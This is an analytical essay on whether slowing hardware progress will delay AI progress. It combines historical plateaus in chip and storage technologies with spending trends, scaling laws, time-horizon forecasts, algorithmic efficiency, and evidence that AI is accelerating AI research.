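AI chips depend on logic, SRAM and DRAM, three of the components that slowed down. Anyone who expects these parts to return to their former growth rates needs to explain what would cause it, and stacked transistors are the only candidate with a working prototype. The record of earlier successor technologies suggests that stacked transistors will arrive later than IBM's earliest date.

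Costs are also rising, which worried Moore more than optics did in 1995. A typical piece of chipmaking equipment had cost $12,000 in 1968 and was heading for $12 million. The newest lithography machines now cost nearly $400 million. Moore also extrapolated the industry's sales growth and found that sales would reach 10 per cent of world output by about 2025. That seemed impossible, so he concluded that growth had to slow. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Defining a Decade* (1997) used similar reasoning to predict that sales growth would flatten before 2019. Sales have stayed far below a tenth of world output. Spending on AI hardware also cannot grow faster than world output indefinitely.

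Even so, rising costs did not stop chipmaking in the decades after Moore's warning. The analyst G. D. Hutcheson points out in Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law* that factories came to cost ten times as much as in the mid-1990s without hitting an economic barrier. Revenue grew enough to pay for them. Whether AI revenue can also keep up with costs depends on what users will pay, which the hardware cases can't show.

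AI also differs from these cases in ways that favour further growth. Its calculations can be split efficiently across many chips, and its budgets are much larger. The four biggest spenders plan to invest more than 25 times as much in 2026 as disk makers earned from drives in 2016. That money can buy more units and pay for research that a shrinking market could not support.

Arithmetic is easier to redesign than storage. A stored bit has to stay readable for years, whereas the result of a multiplication may matter for only a few billionths of a second, and a neural network tolerates small errors in it. So chip designers could switch to shorter numbers and specialised circuits, while disk makers had no similar option. Chip designers have already used up most of those gains, so this difference is less useful for predicting the next decade than for explaining the past one.

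The comparison is therefore much stronger for density than for total compute. In most of the eight cases, users kept getting more of the service after improvement in the component slowed, but they or their suppliers had to pay for more disks, cores, chips or silicon area.

### Choosing which cases to compare

People remember and study plateaus because growth stopped, so these eight cases cannot show how often growth slows, and six out of eight is not a failure rate. The cases are also not independent. Five are silicon chips made with much the same tools, so one lithography problem can slow several at once.

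Stories about limits that engineers overcame have the opposite bias. Hutcheson claims a personal record of 38 to 0 on Moore's law, but that score only counts whether progress stopped, so a fall in density growth from 41 per cent a year to 14 would not be a loss. *Physical Limits of Silicon CMOS* lists supposed barriers at 1 micrometre, 100 nanometres and 10 nanometres and calls all of them wrong, but if the last one refers to gate length, no leading chip has passed it yet.

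How well a forecast did also depends on what it measured. Hard disks plateaued in bits per square inch but not in bytes shipped. Mollick (2006), a historical study of Moore's law, argues that the law looks so accurate partly because people revised it as the industry changed. The doubling time went from one year to two, with a popular version at 18 months, and the chips being counted changed from circuits in general to memory. Treating Moore's law as one trend that lasted fifty years therefore overstates how well a fixed forecast would have done.

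Larger samples reduce the problem of picking famous cases. Sood and colleagues collected performance data on 25 technologies, from light bulbs to wireless links, and tested how well different models predicted the most recent five years. The exponential growth model had a median error of 12 per cent on a logarithmic scale. Assuming no change gave an error of 6 per cent, and the team's own model, in which performance jumps and then stays flat, gave 5 per cent. Giving the exponential model information such as a technology's age and number of competitors cut its error to 7 per cent.

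Assuming no change did well partly because the test period was short and many of the technologies improved rarely. The same assumption would have failed badly for AI compute. Rare improvements also make it harder to tell a plateau from a pause. Optical storage improved about 3.6-fold at a time, with almost eleven years between improvements on average, so ten years without one after Blu-ray would have been normal, but twenty are harder to explain as a pause.

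Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used data on 53 technologies to estimate how uncertain such forecasts are. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a steady drift, meaning that it changes by a fixed amount each year plus a random shock. In the simplest version, with independent shocks, a forecast τ years ahead based on m years of data has an error with variance

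σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from not knowing the true drift.

By the same formula, an eleven-year forecast of disk density, based on fifty years of data with shocks of about 20 per cent, should usually be right to within a factor of about two. Kryder's 2009 projection was more than ten times too high. Random shocks of that size would cause so large an error less than once in a thousand forecasts, so the drift itself had changed. A model with a fixed drift cannot predict such a change, however many technologies its data cover, but counting the grains left in each bit could have given some warning.

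## What slower hardware progress would mean for AI forecasts

Training runs can keep growing while chips improve slowly, as long as developers spend more. At recent rates, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute and better chips for about a quarter. If only the chips slowed down, a tenfold increase in compute would take a few months longer. If spending levelled off, the same increase would take about six years, or more than twelve if chips slowed down too. The effect on AI capabilities would then depend mostly on software, and researchers disagree about whether software can keep improving without more compute.

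### Spending and chips

The compute in a training run equals its cost times the compute that each dollar buys, so

growth in training compute = growth in cost × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 show spending growing 3.5× a year and price-performance growing 1.49× a year. Together these imply that compute grows about 5.2× a year, close to the 5× Epoch AI gets by tracking compute directly. On a logarithmic scale, price-performance accounts for about 24 per cent of the 5.2× growth.

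The close match is partly luck, because the rates cover different periods. The compute trend starts in 2020, while the price-performance figure covers chips sold from 2023 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of 1.36× to 1.66× for price-performance, so its share of the growth is between 20 and 29 per cent. The measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so it leaves out gains from shorter number formats.

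Prices also depend on profit margins. The best-value chip in Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e, delivers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average purchase at the end of 2025, partly because Google pays its suppliers' prices while most other buyers pay Nvidia's prices. If competition closed that gap, the one-time gain could keep price-performance growing at its recent rate for more than two years, even if chips stopped improving.

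### Three futures for compute

If compute grows by a factor g each year, a tenfold increase takes 1/log₁₀(g) years. The table compares recent growth with two slower scenarios. The last row uses an assumed g of 1.2, or 20 per cent growth a year, which is slightly faster than the 11 to 18 per cent a year at which transistor density has been rising. This row represents a future in which designers have run out of other large gains.

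| Future | Growth in compute per year | Years for a tenfold increase | Increase over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trends continue | 5× | 1.4 | 10 million-fold |
| Spending stops growing | 1.49× | 5.8 | 54-fold |
| Spending stops growing and chips slow down | 1.2× | 12.6 | 6-fold |

Slower hardware progress matters much less while spending is still rising. If price-performance grew only 1.2× a year but spending kept growing 3.5×, compute would grow 4.2× a year and a tenfold increase would take 1.6 years. Even if price-performance stopped improving, a tenfold increase would take only 1.8 years.

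Spending can't grow 3.5× a year for ten years, because a training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $276 trillion, more than twice the world's annual output. But spending probably won't stop growing completely. If it grew 3 per cent a year, roughly in line with the world economy, a tenfold increase in compute would take 5.4 years, compared with 5.8 years if spending stayed flat.

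### What scaling laws predict

Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 11 per cent, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported an exponent of about this size in 2020, in the first widely used scaling laws for language models. They advised developers to put most extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more data.

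Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised that advice in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, finding that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarises later work on what had gone wrong. Kaplan's team had used small models, left some of their parameters out of the count and given models of every size the same warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises gradually at the start of training.

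The exponent is also different in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit. Their values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 make κ about 0.15, compared with 0.05 from Kaplan's team. Much of the difference arises because Hoffmann's team subtracted an irreducible floor from the error and Kaplan's team did not. An exponent is therefore hard to interpret without its floor, and 0.05 may be too pessimistic for reducible error. The next table applies both values to the three futures.

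| Growth in compute per year | Cut in reducible error over ten years, exponent 0.05 | Exponent 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 55% | 91% |
| 1.49× | 18% | 45% |
| 1.2× | 9% | 24% |

Neither column shows what a model could do. The error is an average over all the text a model predicts, and most of that text is easy. One commenter on Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) suggests that the remaining error comes largely from things that each appear very rarely in the data. A model with slightly lower average error may therefore have mastered many rare subjects. To forecast capabilities, researchers need to measure how they change with compute.

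### Forecasting the length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) finds that the time horizon of leading models has doubled about every 196 days over the whole record, and about every 131 days since 2023. The tasks are mostly in software and research.

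Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. In their model, the horizon depends only on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a software factor. Better software raises the factor by getting the same result from less compute. Developers improve software by running experiments, which also take compute, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Once growth settles down, this gives

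growth in software factor = (λ/β) × growth in experiment compute

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

The growth rates are logarithmic. λ measures how much extra experiments help, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. The second line assumes that training and experiments keep constant shares of total compute. If γ is also constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so the horizon takes twice as long to double.

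To check whether γ is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in one family share the same software. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line with a slope of about 0.45, so ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. A small drop in prediction error can therefore accompany a large change in what a model can do. The evidence comes from only two families, and the line levelled off slightly at the top.

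Suppose the horizon doubles every 196 days when compute grows 5× a year. By the same proportion, it would double every 2.2 years if spending stopped growing, and every 4.7 years if chip progress also slowed.

Whitfill and colleagues' own forecast used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which stay close to the past trend until about 2028, after which growth slows. They extended the 2029–2030 growth rate into later years. On that path, AI reaches a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability instead of 50, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

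The whole delay comes from spending, since the forecast assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Slower improvement in chips would lengthen the delay, as would a γ that falls as compute grows, which the levelling off in the data weakly suggests. When the researchers allowed for a falling γ, a one-week horizon was delayed by seven years instead of two.

The least secure assumption is that experiment compute alone drives software progress. When the researchers added human staff to the model, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45 per cent. But they based staff growth on OpenAI's past hiring, about 1.6× a year, and did not include AI doing the research. The forecast holds only if AI systems that do research cannot make up for scarce compute. The trend since 2023 is also hard to reconcile with a model in which the horizon grows at a constant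 rate, because a doubling time of 131 days means growth about 50 per cent faster than one of 196 days.

### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

In 2025, Nesov reached a similar date by following the cost of the largest training systems. The system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 had about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026, giving it about 160 times the total speed of the GPT-4 system. Over those four years, speed would grow 3.55× a year and cost would grow 2.35× a year.

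At that pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the first figure just about plausible, and the second plausible only if AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, which he put at 1.4× a year. Training systems would become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

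Nesov's forecast for 2026 was slightly too low. He expected the Abilene site to have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 has 1.5 million. The system he forecast for 2028 would have about 15 million, four times as many as the largest site planned for January of that year, although a developer could combine several sites to reach that total.

Commenters on the essay objected that growth after 2028 could be faster. One argued that factories keep making chips even when budgets are flat, so growth could be 1.56× a year, combining 1.3× from chip production with 1.2× from better hardware. Nesov replied that wafers are not getting cheaper, so more of them would not help a developer with a fixed budget. Another commenter suggested that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink. Nesov calculated that eliminating them would save less than three of the 22 years.

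Nesov also argued that text would run out. Many leading models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. This saves compute but requires more data. At a ratio of 240 tokens per parameter in use, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, while the largest disclosed datasets held about 40 trillion. Repeating the data about five times works nearly as well as using fresh data, but a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens. Developers would have to use the extra compute on something other than natural text, such as video or reasoning practice.

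He doubted that reasoning practice, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes, would help enough. Experiments in 2025 suggested that this training mostly made models better at finding answers they could already reach if given many attempts. The doubt has since weakened. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

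### Distant ceilings and repeated doublings

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how far effective compute could eventually rise.

| Source of growth | Room to improve (orders of magnitude) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | Comparison with human learning |
| Chip technology, conventional chips | about 2 | The 200-fold headroom of CMOS |
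| Chip technology, up to the Landauer limit | about 6 | 10 bits erased per operation |
| Chip production on Earth | about 5 | A larger share of electricity, and far more solar power |
| Chip production in space | a further 9 | All the energy the Sun emits |

The software figure is the least certain. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP and compares it with a future model trained on 10²⁹ FLOP, about 200 times the largest known training run as of mid-2026. If the two were equally capable, software as efficient as the brain would need five orders of magnitude less compute. Forethought then adds another four to ten orders of magnitude, because people spend little of their lives studying and the brain did not evolve for this job. The estimate treats an operation in a brain as equivalent to one in a chip.

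The chip figure is also generous, because real circuits erase many more than 10 bits per operation. An estimate based on 300 bits leaves room for about five orders of magnitude of improvement instead of six. Some of the room to increase production is already gone. Forethought assumed that AI used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, but the AI data centres in place at the end of 2025, with 30 gigawatts of capacity, would use nearly 1 per cent at full power.

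These ceilings are too distant to have much effect on forecasts for the next decade. Even if energy efficiency kept improving at the recent rate of 40 per cent a year, it would take about 41 years to gain six orders of magnitude.

Lu deals with the pace, holding the power budget fixed and letting efficiency double b times a year. The reducible error after t years, as a fraction of its starting value, is then

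(1 + (2^(bt) − 1) / (b ln 2))^(−κ)

With Lu's exponent of 0.063, over a decade the error falls by 31 per cent if efficiency doubles every 16 months, by 25 per cent if it doubles every two years, and by 14 per cent if it does not improve.

That last figure is too high because the formula adds up all the compute used since the start as if it went into one model. Developers normally train each new model from scratch, with the compute available at the time. If only the current year's compute counts, doubling efficiency every two years cuts the error by 20 per cent over a decade, and constant efficiency does not cut it at all. The correction strengthens Lu's conclusion that progress on a fixed budget needs repeated doublings of efficiency.

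Lu's efficiency term includes shorter number formats, better network designs and better use of the hardware as well as better chips, and Lu does not expect chips to supply all the doublings. This broad definition makes the argument easier to accept but less informative about hardware, since software could supply the doublings if chips did not.

### How much software would have to speed up

Estimates of software progress in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. A rate of 3× means that a given capability needs a third as much training compute as a year earlier. Its author's best guess is 10×, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×. Whitfill and colleagues' data imply about 3.5× a year, with a range of 2× to 37×. Progress is hard to measure partly because developers rarely disclose their training compute and some models do better on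 tests than in real use.

If, for example, software improves 3.5× a year and training compute grows 5×, effective compute grows 17.5× a year and a tenfold gain takes about ten months. If spending stopped growing and software kept its pace, effective compute would grow 5.2× a year and a tenfold gain would take 17 months. To make up the whole loss, software would have to improve 11.7× a year, almost twice its present pace on a logarithmic scale. If chip progress also slowed to 1.2× a year, the required pace would be slightly more than twice the present one.

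That calculation assumes software progress doesn't depend on compute, and there are two reasons to think it does. Some improvements save more compute in larger training runs, and researchers need compute to find and test improvements.

### Improvements that work better at scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of that gain by removing improvements from a small language model and measuring how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements raised efficiency less than twofold. Together, the improvements they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that came before Transformers. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

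The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so its advantage grew with compute. When the researchers extended these trends to the training runs of 2023, they found a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. The Transformer accounted for a factor of 352, and the switch from Kaplan's scaling advice to Hoffmann's accounted for a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions may have come from developers using more compute with a few old ones.

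Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* examines algorithmic progress in a world with fixed compute. From 2017 to 2025, training efficiency rose about 21,400-fold at the scales developers used, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that constant scale, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and grew 1.9× per year instead of 3.5×. Most of the 155-fold gain came from one change, the switch to Transformers.

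If spending stopped growing, software progress could therefore slow along with hardware progress. If software improved only 1.9× a year and price-performance 1.49×, effective compute would grow 2.8× a year. A tenfold gain would take a little over two years, compared with ten months now.

Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and they extrapolated the results across five more orders of magnitude. They also did not measure improvements in data or post-training. A writer at Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of recent software progress, partly because capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute. One example is DistilBERT, a small model trained using a larger one, BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

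Forethought also points out that the finding can be evidence for faster progress at fixed compute. Larger training runs may make new kinds of improvement possible, and researchers have had little time to look for them at today's scale. If compute stopped growing now, they might find more improvements at this scale than they did at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how much software can do for a developer short of chips. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million on faster chips (Josephson 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). But DeepSeek benefited most from techniques that work best in large models. In Josephson's tests on a small model, three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. He estimates that the Transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold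 gain in large models.

### Whether AI researchers can replace compute

AI could speed up software progress by doing the research itself, but testing its ideas would still take compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily research labour can substitute for compute in AI companies. Their basic model suggests that labour can easily replace compute. In a second model, which accounts for experiments near the size of the largest training runs getting more expensive every year, labour can hardly replace compute at all. The data were not enough to show which model is right.

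METR published direct evidence in November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results: Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

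Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4× when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning about causes.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive research labour must have become if the pace of AI progress has doubled. Training compute is still growing at its old rate, so software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps 2 to 3. If labour and experiment compute contribute equally to research, software progress scales with the square root of labour, so labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about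 12 times.

By the earlier calculation, a two- to threefold acceleration in software would be enough to offset a stop in spending growth. But METR observed that acceleration at a company whose compute was growing very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the company's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Its researchers had more compute for experiments each month, so the result can't show how much AI would help if that growth stopped. Under Cotra's formula, a company with a tenth of the experiment compute could compensate with ten times the labour, but in Whitfill and Wu's second model, almost no amount of labour would be enough.

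In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. It could only if AI takes over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough, and if each doubling of cumulative research at least doubles the AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for the first condition and 1.07 for the second, and a return above 1 is enough to meet each condition. With uncertainty included, progress keeps accelerating in 49 per cent of simulations.

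However, Tadepalli models only the compute that runs the AI researchers. He leaves out the compute for experiments and training, where a hardware slowdown would be most likely to hold research back. The 49 per cent therefore applies only if shortages of that compute do not matter.

More compute can also speed up progress without making it self-sustaining. In Burtsev (2026), *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, an improvement in AI amplifies itself only if

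(share of the benefit that reaches the next system × boost to research) / (rate at which research gets harder) > 1

This ratio does not include the overall pace of research, so in the simplest version of the model, slower growth in compute would delay self-amplifying progress but not prevent it. But Burtsev notes that a shortage of experimental capacity can reduce the share of the benefit that reaches the next system, in which case slower hardware progress could push the ratio below 1.

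### Chips designed by AI

AI might also speed up hardware progress by designing better chips, which would then run better AI. Forethought counts this as a separate feedback loop from software, with its own limit, but does not estimate how fast it would work.

The loop would probably be slow because every improvement has to be manufactured. In Burtsev's model, the extra progress from an improvement can grow no faster than ln(R)/τ, however fast the research goes, where R is the ratio above and τ is the time the improvement takes to reach a new system. If R is 1.5, the extra progress would take at least ten months to double with a six-month software cycle, and at least 3.4 years with a two-year chip cycle. A new manufacturing process takes five to seven years to reach high volume, so AI could improve circuit layouts much sooner than it could improve the transistors.

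Better designs could still make a large difference if budgets were flat. Raising the growth of price-performance from 1.2× a year to 1.49× would shorten the wait for ten times the compute from 12.6 years to 5.8. Restoring growth of 5× a year would be far harder, because each two-year generation of chips would have to offer 25 times as much computing per dollar as the last. Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the P100 did nine years earlier, in 2016.
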